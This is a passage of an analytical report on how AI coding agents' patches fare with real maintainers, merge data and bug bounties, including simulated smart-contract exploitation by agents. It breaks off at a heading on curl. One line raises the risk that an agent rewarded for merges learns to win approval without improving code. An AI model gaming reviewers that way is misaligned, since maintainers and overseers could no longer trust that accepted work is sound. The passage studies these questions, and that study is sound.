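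A rejection may reflect the reviewer's taste more than the patch. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers knew that some submissions came from people but not which ones. They accepted only about 68% of the human fixes. METR divides each model's acceptance rate by this baseline:

adjusted rate = share of AI patches accepted ÷ share of human fixes accepted

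If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 34 ÷ 68 = 50%. The test scores need no adjustment, because every human fix passes the tests.

### How large the gap is

After the adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test score on average, with a standard error of 2.7. Before the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

METR's counts of passing patches for each model imply that, on average, about 56% of attempts passed the tests. The maintainers therefore accepted about 21% of all attempts, or a little over 30% after adjusting for the 68% baseline. They rejected more than 60% of the patches that passed the tests. METR's headline finding, that they would not merge roughly half of these patches, includes the same adjustment.

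The adjustment may somewhat overstate how many of the AI's patches were good. Dividing the acceptance rate by 68% assumes that maintainers reject 32% of good patches by mistake but never accept a bad one, and reviewers who sometimes reject good work presumably also accept some bad work. The maintainers accepted about 37% of the passing patches. If they accepted no bad patches, 55% of the passing patches were good, but if they accepted 10% of the bad ones, only about 47% were.

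The baseline is also uncertain by about 13 points either way, because it comes from only 47 reviews. METR's confidence intervals leave out this sampling error. With a baseline from 55% to 81%, the average gap would be about 18 to 30 points. It would disappear only if maintainers accepted as few as 37% of the human fixes.

The adjusted gap appeared in all three projects, at 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so it is impossible to tell whether the project or the reviewer was stricter.

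Maintainers also estimated how close each patch was to being mergeable. They judged about 85% of the human fixes to be at least 80% of the way there. When METR counted AI patches that met this lower standard as successful, the AI success rate was still 23.8 points below the test score, before any adjustment. Disagreement over finishing touches therefore explains perhaps a third of the unadjusted gap.

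### Why maintainers rejected patches

Some of the rejected patches did not fix the reported bug, introduced new bugs, or damaged unrelated code. Wang and colleagues found such false passes by writing extra tests. Other patches worked, but the maintainer found them verbose or inconsistent with the project's conventions, which the hidden tests don't check.

The mix of problems differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its passing patches functionally wrong. Claude Opus 4 had only slightly more patches accepted than 3.7 Sonnet, though many of its failures were less serious because more patches passed the tests and fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

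METR also expressed the gap as a time horizon, the task length (measured by how long the task takes a person) at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and 8 minutes when it meant that maintainers would accept the patch. Both figures are rough because most SWE-bench tasks fall within a narrow range of lengths.

### Which conditions helped the AI and which hurt it

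The AI's single attempts were compared with the final versions of human fixes, which most contributors revise after feedback. Reviewers who recognised a merged fix might also have been more willing to accept it, which would raise the baseline and lower the AI's adjusted score. With working automated checks, the AI could have corrected some formatting faults before review.

Besides waiving the need for tests, METR made acceptance easier by removing leftover debugging files from the patches. The maintainers may also have been less suspicious of bugs because they knew the patches had passed a set of tests. It is unclear whether paid, hypothetical reviews are stricter or more lenient than real ones.

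The lack of revision is probably the most important of these conditions, because a maintainer who likes most of a patch would normally ask for changes and review it again. The 24-point gap is therefore good evidence about first drafts, but we can learn little from it about how many patches a project would merge after a round or two of comments.

METR claims that someone who reads a 60% test score as "resolves 60% of real issues" will overestimate how useful the agent is without further guidance. It does not claim that the models were incapable of passing review, and it thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. It also does not claim that it compared AI with people on equal terms, or that benchmarks are useless for comparing models.

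### An earlier test on larger changes

METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a smaller comparison on 18 issues from two large projects, stdlib-js and Hypothesis. Each issue had taken the original developers between 20 minutes and four hours. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the developers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR staff then reviewed one attempt for each of 15 issues and judged that none could be merged as it stood.

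Only four of those 15 patches had passed the tests, so this is weak evidence about passing patches. If maintainers would accept 37% of such patches, as in the later study, they would still reject all four about 16% of the time. The reviewers also were not maintainers of the projects, and they judged each patch against the human version.

All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, a requirement METR waived in 2026. Three of the four had poor documentation, and three had formatting or similar errors. For one patch, the agent correctly wrote a function that runs a given operation on every item in a list, but the patch's tests and documentation were inadequate.

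The METR reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch mergeable, about a third of the average time for the original work. They call these estimates very rough. If the estimates are even roughly right, a passing patch saved much of the work even though a project could not have merged it as submitted.

These tasks were also much larger than those in the 2026 study, with human changes averaging over 500 lines compared with about 17. Maintainers may therefore accept larger pieces of AI work less often than they accepted short bug fixes, especially in projects with strict standards for tests and documentation.

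### Have newer models closed the gap?

METR estimated that the adjusted acceptance rate rose more slowly than the test score, by 9.6 points a year with a standard error of 5.5. METR treats this as weak evidence. Without GPT-5, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than the test score.

The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* reanalyses the same data and reaches a bolder conclusion, that language models had not become better at programming for over a year. It compares three descriptions of the acceptance rates: a rising line, a single step up, and no change. It fits each one to all but one of the data points, then uses it to predict the missing point. The "no change" version had the smallest average squared error (0.0100), followed by the step (0.0117) and the line (0.0129).

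Five models are too few to support that. The three versions typically miss by about 10, 11 and 11 points, so they predict almost equally well. "No change" also predicts best when the data include Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although METR describes the improvement from that model to the next as large. A method that fails to detect such a large improvement can't show that smaller ones stopped. Acceptance rates also don't show the shift from patches that failed the tests to patches with only quality problems.

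METR researcher Becker expects the gap to close quickly, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. He argues that if AI capabilities double every three to six months, even a tenfold shortfall won't last long. At that pace, the time horizon based on maintainers' decisions would grow from 8 to 50 minutes in about eight to 16 months. But this assumes acceptance by maintainers improves as fast as other measures of capability, which METR's data are too noisy to establish.

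No one seems to have published a repeat with newer models, and test scores have risen a lot since. By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.0% on SWE-bench Verified, according to Vals AI, which runs benchmarks on AI models. Some of that rise may come from remembered answers, since OpenAI found flaws in at least 16.4% of the tasks. Subtracting 24 points from 97% would not give a current acceptance rate.

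*Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) assessed code quality with automatic tools instead of maintainers. It compared Claude Sonnet 4 with the newer Claude Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek R1 with the newer V3.2, on 300 SWE-bench tasks. The newer models solved more tasks, with Claude rising from 108 to 133 and DeepSeek from 79 to 133. On the tasks both models in a pair solved, the study found no significant difference in security, reliability or maintainability.

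That comparison is fairer than comparing all solved tasks, because the newer models also solved tasks that the older ones could not. But the tools check for general faults, not for whether a patch follows a particular project's conventions. A maintainer might well see an improvement that the tools miss, as METR's reviewers did with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Adding reviewers' requirements to the tests

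Asking maintainers to review every new model's patches would be slow, so some researchers have tried to write maintainers' requirements into the benchmark. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes these requirements from real review comments. For example, a contributor to Pydantic, a Python library for checking data, wrote a change that left certain extra fields out of the output. The change worked, but a reviewer objected that it altered a public interface and would break other people's code. The contributor switched to a design that kept the interface intact.

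He and colleagues use a language model to find such requirements, then move each one to a suitable place in another project. An AI agent then plants a bug there and writes one test for the bug and another for the requirement. It also has to write two fixes, one that passes only the first test and one that passes both. The first fix shows that the requirement goes beyond repairing the bug, and the second shows that the requirement can be met. After automatic checks and a manual review, the benchmark had 303 tasks in 75 projects.

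Four models attempted every task twice, once without seeing the requirement and once with it in the instructions:

| Model | Fixed the bug, requirement hidden | Also met the requirement | Fixed the bug, requirement stated | Also met the requirement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6% | 41.3% | 74.9% | 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.0% | 38.0% | 66.7% | 42.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 71.6% | 36.3% | 61.7% | 39.6% |
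| GPT-4o-mini | 15.8% | 3.3% | 9.2% | 4.3% |

Even when the requirement was stated, 221 of the 644 patches that fixed the bug (34.3%) violated it. When it was hidden, the rates in the table imply that about half did.

The resemblance to METR's "roughly half" is a coincidence. He and colleagues built every task around a requirement that a natural fix would break, so the benchmark can't show how often natural fixes break requirements in ordinary work. They also left out requests about formatting, naming, documentation and tests, areas where METR's reviewers found many of the faults.

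The difference between the two conditions is more useful, because it tests METR's suggestion that better instructions would help. For GPT-5.5, stating the requirement cut the shortfall by about a third, from 34.3 to 22.1 points. GPT-5.4-mini gained only 3.3 points overall, because it fixed fewer of the bugs when it was also given a requirement to meet. Each model ran only once per task and condition, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

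*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that covers more of what reviewers look for. The benchmark comes from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote 150 tasks and decided which faults would stop them from merging a patch. A patch with any of these faults scores zero, and other patches earn points for meeting further criteria, such as readable code.

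Hidden tests check whether the patch works. The agent's own tests must fail on the old code, which shows that they can detect the bug. Other checks limit which files the agent may change. A language model grades code quality and can adapt the hidden tests to different function names, which should prevent correct patches from being failed, as in pylint-4551.

At its launch in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks and 43% more criteria that can block a merge. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% on the previous version to 45.5% on the new one, and GPT-6 Astra fell from 53.3% to 42.8%. Weaker models lost more, with Kimi K3 falling from 44.2% to 17.7%.

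None of these scores is a merge rate. Patches can lose points for minor faults, so the share with no blocking fault is at least as high as the score and probably higher. Lu and colleagues give no human baseline like METR's 68%. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged, so the merged change might not pass. In one case, an AI agent auditing the tasks found a security flaw in the merged code, which Cognition reported to the project. Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, but this makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the criteria are fair.

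Maintainers' grading criteria can be strict. In one published example, the agent had to send every warning in a program through a new function. For a warning several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The output was identical, but a later change to the function could have sent the first line to a different place from the rest. The maintainer had made this a blocking fault, so the patch scored zero. In a live review, the maintainer could have noted the problem in a short comment and merged the corrected patch.

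## What do real merge decisions show about AI pull requests?

METR's reviewers judged patches that no project was going to use. Researchers also have records of real decisions about AI-written code, most of them made since coding agents became common in 2025. In one earlier experiment, researchers submitted AI-written patches themselves.

### Repairnator

In 2017 and 2018, a team of software researchers ran Repairnator, a program that wrote bug fixes for open-source Java projects. It used older repair algorithms instead of a language model. Many projects use a continuous integration service, which compiles the code and runs the tests after every change. Repairnator watched one such service for test failures, reproduced them and looked for a small change that made the tests pass. If it found one, a team member checked that the patch looked like something a person would write, then opened a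 pull request.

In *Human-competitive Patches in Automatic Program Repair with Repairnator* (2018), Monperrus, Urli and colleagues counted a patch as a success only if it arrived before the developer's own fix and the developer merged it. In 2017 Repairnator examined 11,523 builds with test failures and found 15 patches, but every one came too late or was of low quality.

Repairnator did better in the first half of 2018. It processed 6,173 failures and drafted 102 patches, according to *Repairnator patches programs automatically* (Monperrus, Urli and colleagues, 2019). The team proposed 12 of these, and developers merged five, the first less than two hours after the build failed.

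Developers therefore accepted 42% of the patches they received, but those were only 5% of the patches Repairnator wrote and 0.08% of the failures it examined. A person chose which patches to send, so the 42% also reflects that person's judgement. For the seven patches they did not accept, the project's owner either never replied or asked for further changes, which Repairnator could not make.

Three of the five merges were in small or little-used repositories that had received almost no outside contributions before. GitHub numbers each repository's issues and pull requests in order, and these three pull requests were numbered 1, 2 and 3.

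Repairnator submitted its patches as "Luc Esape", an invented software engineer with a profile picture. The Repairnator team did this because earlier research had found that developers accept a contribution from a bot less readily than an identical one from a person. The team later disclosed on each pull request that Luc was a bot. The disguise removed one source of bias, but the developers did not know they were part of an experiment. It also caused a practical problem at Eclipse Ditto, where a developer asked Luc to sign the project's licence agreement and the team did not know whether a bot could.

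### What the AIDev merge rates measure

Today's coding agents mostly submit pull requests for ordinary users, without a researcher choosing the tasks. *AIDev* (2026) describes a dataset of 932,791 such pull requests from 116,211 repositories. They come from Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub's Copilot, Cognition's Devin and Anthropic's Claude Code. *AIDev* identifies them by bot accounts, labels and commit information.

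Many studies use a subset of 33,596 pull requests to repositories with at least 100 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) found that projects had merged 71.5% of them, closed 21.6% without merging and left 6.9% open. The merge rate was 82.6% for Codex, 53.8% for Devin and 43.0% for Copilot. The overall rate mostly reflects Codex, which supplied nearly two thirds of the pull requests. The other four agents together had a merge rate of about 51%.

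These rates can't be used to rank the agents by ability, because the agents' work reaches projects in different ways. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), a maintainer assigns Copilot an issue and the agent opens the pull request itself. Developers start Codex, Cursor and Claude Code directly, often from an editor or terminal. They can inspect the result and discard it before it becomes a pull request, and AIDev does not record the attempts they discard.

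Suppose two agents each write a good patch in 50 out of 100 attempts, and projects merge only the good ones. The first agent opens a pull request for every patch, so its merge rate is 50%. Users of the second agent discard 40 of its bad patches and submit the remaining 60 patches, 50 of them good, so its merge rate is 83%.

The person who submits a pull request may also merge it. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, found that 77.51% of merged agent pull requests were opened and merged by the same account, compared with 57.63% of merged human ones. Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran (2026), in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects*, report that half of Codex's decided pull requests got a decision in under an hour, and that 98.2% of all its pull requests have no review comments. A developer who merges their own pull request may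 well have tested the code carefully, but the merge is not an independent judgement of the work.

Task type also affects merge rates, but it does not explain the gap between Codex and Copilot. Projects merge documentation changes more often than bug fixes, and bug fixes make up 40% of Copilot's pull requests, compared with 20% of Codex's. Yet if Copilot had Codex's mix of tasks and kept its own merge rate for each type, its overall rate would still be about 43%. These categories are broad, however, so Copilot's bug fixes may be much harder than Codex's.

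The agents rank differently in other samples. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), Claude's pull requests were significantly more likely to be merged than those of Copilot, Cursor or Devin, and there was no significant difference between Claude and Codex. Merge rates rose for some agents and fell for others between quarters.

### Why pull requests fail

In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read the comments, test results and commits for 717 closed pull requests to find out what rejections mean. The projects, which all had at least 500 stars, had rejected 353 of the pull requests and merged 364.

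Only 35.7% of the rejections were clear agent failures, such as changes that broke the tests or that a reviewer said did not work. Another 31.2% were for workflow reasons, such as the pull request being a duplicate, going inactive or having been opened only as a test. The remaining 33.1% had no visible reason. Some of those may also have been bad patches, so the share of agent failures could be between about 36% and 69%.

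The mix varied a lot between agents. About 48% of Codex's rejections were clear failures, compared with 24% of Devin's. Multiplying each agent's rejection rate in Peralta and colleagues' full dataset by these shares gives a rough failure rate per pull request:

| Agent | Rejected | Clear agent failure | Clear failure or no visible reason |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Codex | 29% | 14% | 24% |
| Copilot | 41% | 14% | 29% |
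| Devin | 46% | 11% | 25% |

The large differences in the first column nearly disappear in the other two. The estimates are rough, since Copilot's rest on only 57 inspected rejections. They also leave out bad work that projects merged, and they depend on what counts as a workflow cause. For example, if a maintainer closes an AI's pull request because somebody else sent a better fix, the record may show only that the AI's pull request became unnecessary.

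Merges need the same scrutiny, because the agent did not always finish the work alone. Reviewers took an active part in 15.4% of the inspected merges. In half of these, the agent revised its patch after feedback, and in the other half a reviewer added commits. These changes mostly dealt with missing tests, the project's automated checks or its conventions, and less often with the code's main function. Reviewers took part in 29 of Copilot's 49 inspected merges but only one of Codex's 167.

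For some purposes, a merge after feedback should count as a full success, since human contributors revise their work too. A merge after a maintainer has rewritten part of the patch is weaker evidence about the agent, and the merge rate doesn't include the time the maintainer spent.

### Does acceptance depend on the fix?

In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied changes meant to make software run faster or use fewer resources. They could check the value of such changes by running the code. They identified 1,262 of these performance fixes in 582 repositories, from the five AIDev agents and Google's Jules. Projects had merged 57% of the 1,105 that were no longer open.

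Acceptance rose with the number of pull requests by the same agent that the repository had already merged:

| Repository's history with the agent | Fixes accepted |
|---|---:|
| No earlier pull requests | 37% |
| Earlier pull requests, none merged | 31% |
| 1–4 merged | 51% |
| 5–19 merged | 58% |
| 20 or more merged | 70% |

The repository's overall record with AI agents mattered even more. Maintainers accepted 33% of the performance fixes in repositories that had merged at most 40% of earlier agent pull requests, compared with 84% in repositories that had merged over 90%.

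By contrast, merged and rejected fixes had similar kinds of inefficiency and came with tests about equally often. Rejected fixes were slightly more likely to include a measurement of the improvement. Merged fixes removed more old code, and this difference held up within individual agents and repositories. Deletions made up 26% of their changed lines, compared with 15% for rejected fixes.

The code may still influence maintainers' decisions. Qi and colleagues also gave an AI judge 40 pairs of fixes, each with one merged and one rejected fix from the same agent in the same repository. Without being told the outcomes, the judge preferred the merged fix in 33 pairs, often because it was simpler. The judge may have seen some outcomes in training, and some merged fixes had probably improved during review. Still, the result suggests that the fixes differed in ways the study's categories missed.

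A repository's history is also hard to interpret. Maintainers may trust an agent because it has done good work for them, in which case the history partly reflects quality. Or a developer may routinely merge whatever their own agent produces. Either way, an agent can raise its merge rate without writing better code, by working in repositories whose maintainers merge more readily.

One case from crewAI, a software project for building AI agents, comes close to showing how the same patch fares when an AI submits it and when a human does. Devin, an AI coding agent, proposed deleting two lines that it said duplicated some text. An automated review appeared under a maintainer's account, nobody approved the change, and Devin closed the pull request for inactivity after eight days. Four weeks later, a human developer proposed deleting the same two lines. Another contributor approved the change within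 seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes after that.

The code was the same, but the author, the timing and the available reviewers differed, so the case can't show that bias against bots was the cause. In a broader 2021 study by Wyrich and colleagues, which Qi and colleagues cite, projects merged 37% of pull requests from bots and 73% of those from people, though the bots may also have sent less useful changes.

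Agent and human pull requests can have very different merge rates overall but almost the same rate once approved. In five repositories, projects merged 41% of agent pull requests, nearly all from Devin, and 80% of human ones. Someone other than the author had approved 35% of the agent pull requests and 53% of the human ones. Of those approved, projects merged 95% of the agent pull requests and 96% of the human ones.

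Much of the remaining gap came from human authors who merged their own work without approval, which Devin generally could not do. The rate of merges by someone other than the author was 39% for agents and 35% for people. A human merge rate is therefore a poor baseline for an agent unless the same rules apply to both.

### Do the merged fixes deliver?

A merged performance fix may not improve performance. The owner of wavesurfer.js, a library for displaying sound, used Codex to write a change meant to store the results of some calculations so that zooming would not repeat them. He merged it four minutes after opening the pull request. Qi and colleagues found that the code checks a stored value that it never sets, so it repeats the calculations every time it draws a newly decoded sound.

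To test this more widely, they re-ran 30 merged fixes and compared each with the code it replaced, using three sizes of workload. A fix met their delivery criterion if it cut median resource use on the largest workload by at least 5%, the difference was statistically clear, and it achieved any specific improvement the pull request had claimed.

Eighteen fixes met this criterion. Three brought a smaller improvement than claimed, and nine brought no significant improvement or made the software slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behaviour on inputs that the pull request had not tested, in ways its description did not mention. In one Java library, a faster search could no longer find certain items if the program had added them in descending order. The project later fixed this.

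The agents' own tests would have caught few of these problems. In 17 of the 28 cases where the tests could run on the old code, they also passed on that code, so they could not show whether the fix had made a difference.

Qi and colleagues also tried to re-run 30 rejected fixes that had come with a measurement. Twenty-three ran, and the claimed improvement held up fully in six, partly in four and not at all in 13. We can't conclude from this that maintainers kept the better fixes, because the merged and rejected fixes were tested differently. A rejected fix had to reach only half its claimed improvement, but an AI agent had to invent the workload for 16 of the 23. The merged fixes came from a hand-picked set that was easy to build and run.

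The results show that some merged fixes don't work and some rejected ones do, but not how common either is, because neither group was a random sample of performance fixes written by agents.

### What happens to the code after the merge

Later changes to a project can reveal faults that its reviewers missed. One such change is a revert, which undoes an earlier change. Nachuma and Zibran decided against using reverts as a main outcome because projects also undo changes for reasons other than faults, such as a redesign.

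In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) instead searched for bug fixes that followed a merged agent pull request within 30 days and changed at least one of the same files. An AI judge, which they checked against human annotators, then decided whether the second change repaired the first. About 23% of the 4,505 agent merges had a possible follow-up fix, but only 4.5% had a confirmed one.

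Over the same period, 3.68% of agent merges and 2.34% of human merges had a confirmed later fix. Within the same repositories, the odds of a confirmed fix were 1.62 times as high for agent merges as for human merges (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Codex, which had the highest merge rate in AIDev, also had the highest rate of later fixes, at 5.5%, compared with 3.5% for Copilot.

The true rates are probably higher, because a fault counted only if somebody noticed and repaired it within a month and the repair was in the dataset. AIDev has a fairly complete record of agent pull requests but apparently only a small sample of human ones, roughly six merged pull requests per repository over half a year. People write most of the fixes to human code, so the search may have missed more fixes to human code than to agent code. That would exaggerate the difference between the agent and human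 rates. Missing fixes written by people would also inflate the share of confirmed fixes to an agent's merges that the same agent wrote (69.6%).

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed agent and human code in 182 repositories. Projects changed both at similar rates overall, but agent code needed significantly more bug fixes and introduced more security weaknesses. The maintenance burden of agent code was about 6% higher for every 10-point increase in the share of a project's changes that were not reviewed. Review may catch faults early, or projects that review more may be better run.

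Some of these results depend on how researchers analyse the data. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, tracked 854,139 lines of code from 2,802 merged pull requests and analysed them in 88 ways. Code from agents that work under some human supervision, mostly Copilot, tended to stay unchanged longer than human code. When the researchers treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses showed that projects changed Devin's code sooner than human code. Only three did when the researchers accounted for lines in the same repository often changing together. When Rahman and colleagues repeated Xia and Miller's analysis on their own data, the result on bug fixes depended on how they identified the fixes.

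Even a reliable measure of how long code survives would be weak evidence of quality by itself. A line may stay unchanged for a year because it works, or because nobody uses that part of the program. Counting follow-up fixes can make heavily used code look worse, because people have more chances to find its faults.

### What to record beside a merge

A merge shows that someone with push access chose to put the change into the project. If that person was independent of the submitter and reviewed the patch, the merge is good evidence that the maintainers wanted the change and found it acceptable, but weaker evidence that the code works as described. A merge by the user who ran the agent shows mainly that the user was satisfied. When an agent closes a pull request for inactivity, the closure may not reflect any human decision.

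For a live evaluation, the most important record is the full list of attempts, including those that the operator discarded. Repairnator's figures of 42%, 5% and 0.08% all describe the same five merges. Besides the list, an evaluator should record:

- who chose the task, opened the pull request and merged it, and how these people are connected to the project
- whether anyone reviewed the patch, and whether the reviewer knew that an AI had written it
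- the first version and the merged version, with every human edit between them
- the repository's earlier decisions on pull requests from this agent and from others
- the stated reason for a rejection, with "unknown" as a separate category
- the result of an independent test of what the patch claims to do
- later repairs and reverts over a period fixed in advance, with the reason for each.

The independent test matters even more if the agent's training rewards merges, because the agent may learn to win approval without improving the code.

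Qi and colleagues recommend comparing results within the same repository, so that an agent doesn't look better merely because it works in projects that merge pull requests more readily. An evaluator could also assign open issues at random to different agents, or to agents and people, and give them all the same rights to revise and merge. No agent in AIDev received its issues this way, so differences between the agents' merge rates reflect both their ability and the choices of the people who used them.

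## What happens when AI reports enter real bug bounties?

Bug bounties avoid one weakness of merge data, because the person who submits a report can't also approve it. The organisation pays for the reports it accepts, so it has a reason to check them.

### How a bounty decides what to pay

A bounty report describes a flaw and gives steps to reproduce it. As Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) note in *BountyBench*, reports are often unclear or incomplete, and settling one can take weeks or months of messages. The organisation has to answer four questions:

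- Is the flaw real, and is it a security problem? Many reports describe ordinary bugs or behaviour that the documentation already explains.
- How severe is it? curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, paid about $500 for a low-severity flaw, $2,500 for a medium one and almost $5,000 for a high one, according to Stenberg's *curl bug-bounty stats*. Reporters usually rated their findings several degrees higher than curl's team did.
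- Has somebody else already reported it? Programmes normally pay only the first reporter. GitLab's *HackerOne Process*, a guide for the company's own staff, tells them to close duplicates and invalid reports once they have dealt with the most urgent new ones.
- Is it within scope? curl's bounty covered its software but not its website or mail server.

A replay can check the first point by running the agent's work, and it takes the severity from the old award, without the argument over it. It doesn't test for duplicates, because the agent has no competitors, or for scope, because researchers select flaws that an organisation has already paid for.

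### Replaying old bounties

Zhang and colleagues rebuilt 25 real software systems containing 40 flaws that had earned bounties. In one task, the agent has to find a flaw without being told where to look, and write a program that demonstrates it. The evaluator runs this program on the flawed version and on versions with a known flaw repaired. If the program works on the flawed version but fails on at least one repaired version, the agent has found a listed flaw. Clear damage, such as a crashed server, also counts. In another task, the agent gets the details of a flaw and has to repair it.

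Agents had up to three attempts at each task. Six of the eight found at least one flaw:

| Agent | Flaws found (of 40) | Past awards | Running cost | Awards per dollar spent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Codex with o3-high | 5 | $3,720 | $123 | $30 |
| Codex with o4-mini | 2 | $2,400 | $70 | $34 |
| Claude Code | 2 | $1,350 | $185 | $7 |
| Custom agent with Gemini 2.5 | 1 | $1,080 | $66 | $16 |
| Custom agent with Claude 3.7 | 2 | $1,025 | $203 | $5 |
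| Custom agent with DeepSeek-R1 | 1 | $125 | $115 | $1 |

The one flaw Gemini found was worth more than the two that the custom Claude agent found. None of the agents found the most valuable flaw, which had earned $30,485, about eight times the best agent's total. The running costs for Codex and Claude Code are estimates.

Together the agents "earned" $9,700, but this total counts an award once for every agent that found the flaw. Counting each award only once leaves $5,825. For repairs, where the best agents succeeded 90% of the time, the total falls from $69,508 to about $14,800. If these agents had competed in a real programme, the rule about duplicates would therefore have removed much of the money.

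Most of the flaws became public in 2024 or 2025, and $7,920 of the $9,700 came from flaws disclosed after the model's training cutoff, so its memory of published flaws probably explains little of the result. However, an agent may get no credit for finding a real flaw that Zhang and colleagues had not listed, even though a live programme might pay for it.

Replays can also fail to penalize false reports. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) describes EVMbench, which uses 120 flaws from 40 code repositories that human auditors searched in past contests. When agents look for flaws, an AI judge measures the share of these known flaws that they report. An agent could add 50 false claims without lowering that share, though a real triager would have to read them all.

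### Past thefts and newer contracts

In a project for Anthropic's fellowship programme, Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested AI agents on past thefts rather than bounties. Their benchmark, SCONE-bench, has 405 smart contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer cryptocurrency automatically. For each one, the evaluator restores a private copy of the blockchain as it stood at a chosen point in the past, so no real money is at risk. The agent has an hour, and it passes if it ends with at least 0.1 units more of the blockchain's currency than it started with.

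Ten models, with eight attempts each, together exploited 207 of the contracts and took a simulated $550.1 million. To limit contamination, Xiao and colleagues then counted only contracts robbed after the models' training cutoffs. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of these roughly 34 contracts (55.8%), worth up to $4.6 million.

Two contracts supplied 92% of that money. On one of them, Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million and GPT-5 took $1.12 million. A success rate would count these results as equal, so Xiao and colleagues prefer to measure dollars, which are what an attacker cares about. But they also found that the amount taken depended mainly on how much the contract held and little on how complex the exploit was, so the dollar total is a better measure of possible damage than of skill.

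Every contract in the benchmark had a known flaw, so the benchmark can't measure how much an agent would spend searching sound contracts. In October 2025, Xiao and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 once on each of 2,849 newer contracts with no known flaw. Both agents found two flaws, worth $3,694 in total. The GPT-5 run cost $3,476, for a profit of $218. If GPT-5 had found only the larger flaw, worth about $2,500, the run would have lost nearly $1,000.

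The success rate on new contracts was 0.07%, compared with 55.8% in the replay. Most of the new contracts may have had no flaws to find, and the agents had fewer attempts, so the 800-fold gap doesn't measure how much worse the agents were on them. Nobody knows how many flaws they missed. But anyone hunting for new flaws also has to pay for the searches that find nothing, so the second run is better evidence of whether the hunt would be profitable.

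This run was still a simulation, with no one to accept a report or pay for it. One developer did not reply to Xiao and colleagues, and they found no way to contact the other. Later events confirmed both flaws. An anonymous rescuer recovered the money at risk from one contract, and a real attacker took about $1,000 from the other four days after the agent found that flaw. The larger flaw could have yielded nearly $19,000 in June, when more money was available.

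### XBOW's record on HackerOne

XBOW, a security company, entered its AI system in real programmes on HackerOne, which hosts bounties for many organisations. The system reached first place on the US leaderboard in June 2025. *XBOW on HackerOne* (Waisman, 2025) reports that the system then came first globally for the second quarter, and that the company stopped pursuing the ranking after that.

The company says in *The Road to Top 1* that it submitted nearly 1,060 reports. It gives these outcomes, which add up to 1,044:

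| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---:|
| Resolved | 130 |
| Triaged (mostly acknowledged but not resolved) | 303 |
| New or awaiting review | 158 |
| Duplicate | 208 |
| Informative (closed without being treated as a flaw to fix) | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |

Programmes had ruled on 886 of these reports. They accepted 433, or 49%, if "triaged" counts as acceptance, but only 15% if only resolved flaws count. Adding duplicates to the 433, since most were probably real flaws, raises the figure to 72%. XBOW also claims that programme owners confirmed every submission, which is inconsistent with its own counts.

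The severity figures have a similar problem. XBOW lists 885 reports over 90 days that programme owners rated from low to critical. Only 591 of all its reports were accepted or still undecided. If both counts cover the same submissions, nearly 300 of the rated reports were duplicates or rejections.

HackerOne's leaderboard ranks people by reputation, which The Donut's *Science & Emerging Tech* (2025), a newsletter, describes as a count of reported vulnerabilities weighted by importance. That favours a system that can scan thousands of applications at once. According to Stenberg, HackerOne lowers a reporter's reputation for reports closed as not applicable but not for those closed as informative, so XBOW's 209 informative reports probably didn't hurt its ranking. First place is good evidence that XBOW found many flaws that organisations cared about, including a previously unknown one in a Palo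 Alto Networks product that affected over 2,000 hosts. The ranking doesn't show that a typical XBOW report was better than a person's.

XBOW's staff reviewed every report before submission, as HackerOne's policy on automated tools required, and helped interpret each programme's scope. One programme still removed XBOW for using an automatic scanner. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads XBOW's work, credits built-in checks that don't rely on a language model, according to NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, though XBOW says some of them do use one. The company's account omits the number of findings staff held back, the total payout and the running cost.

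### curl's bounty, before and after AI

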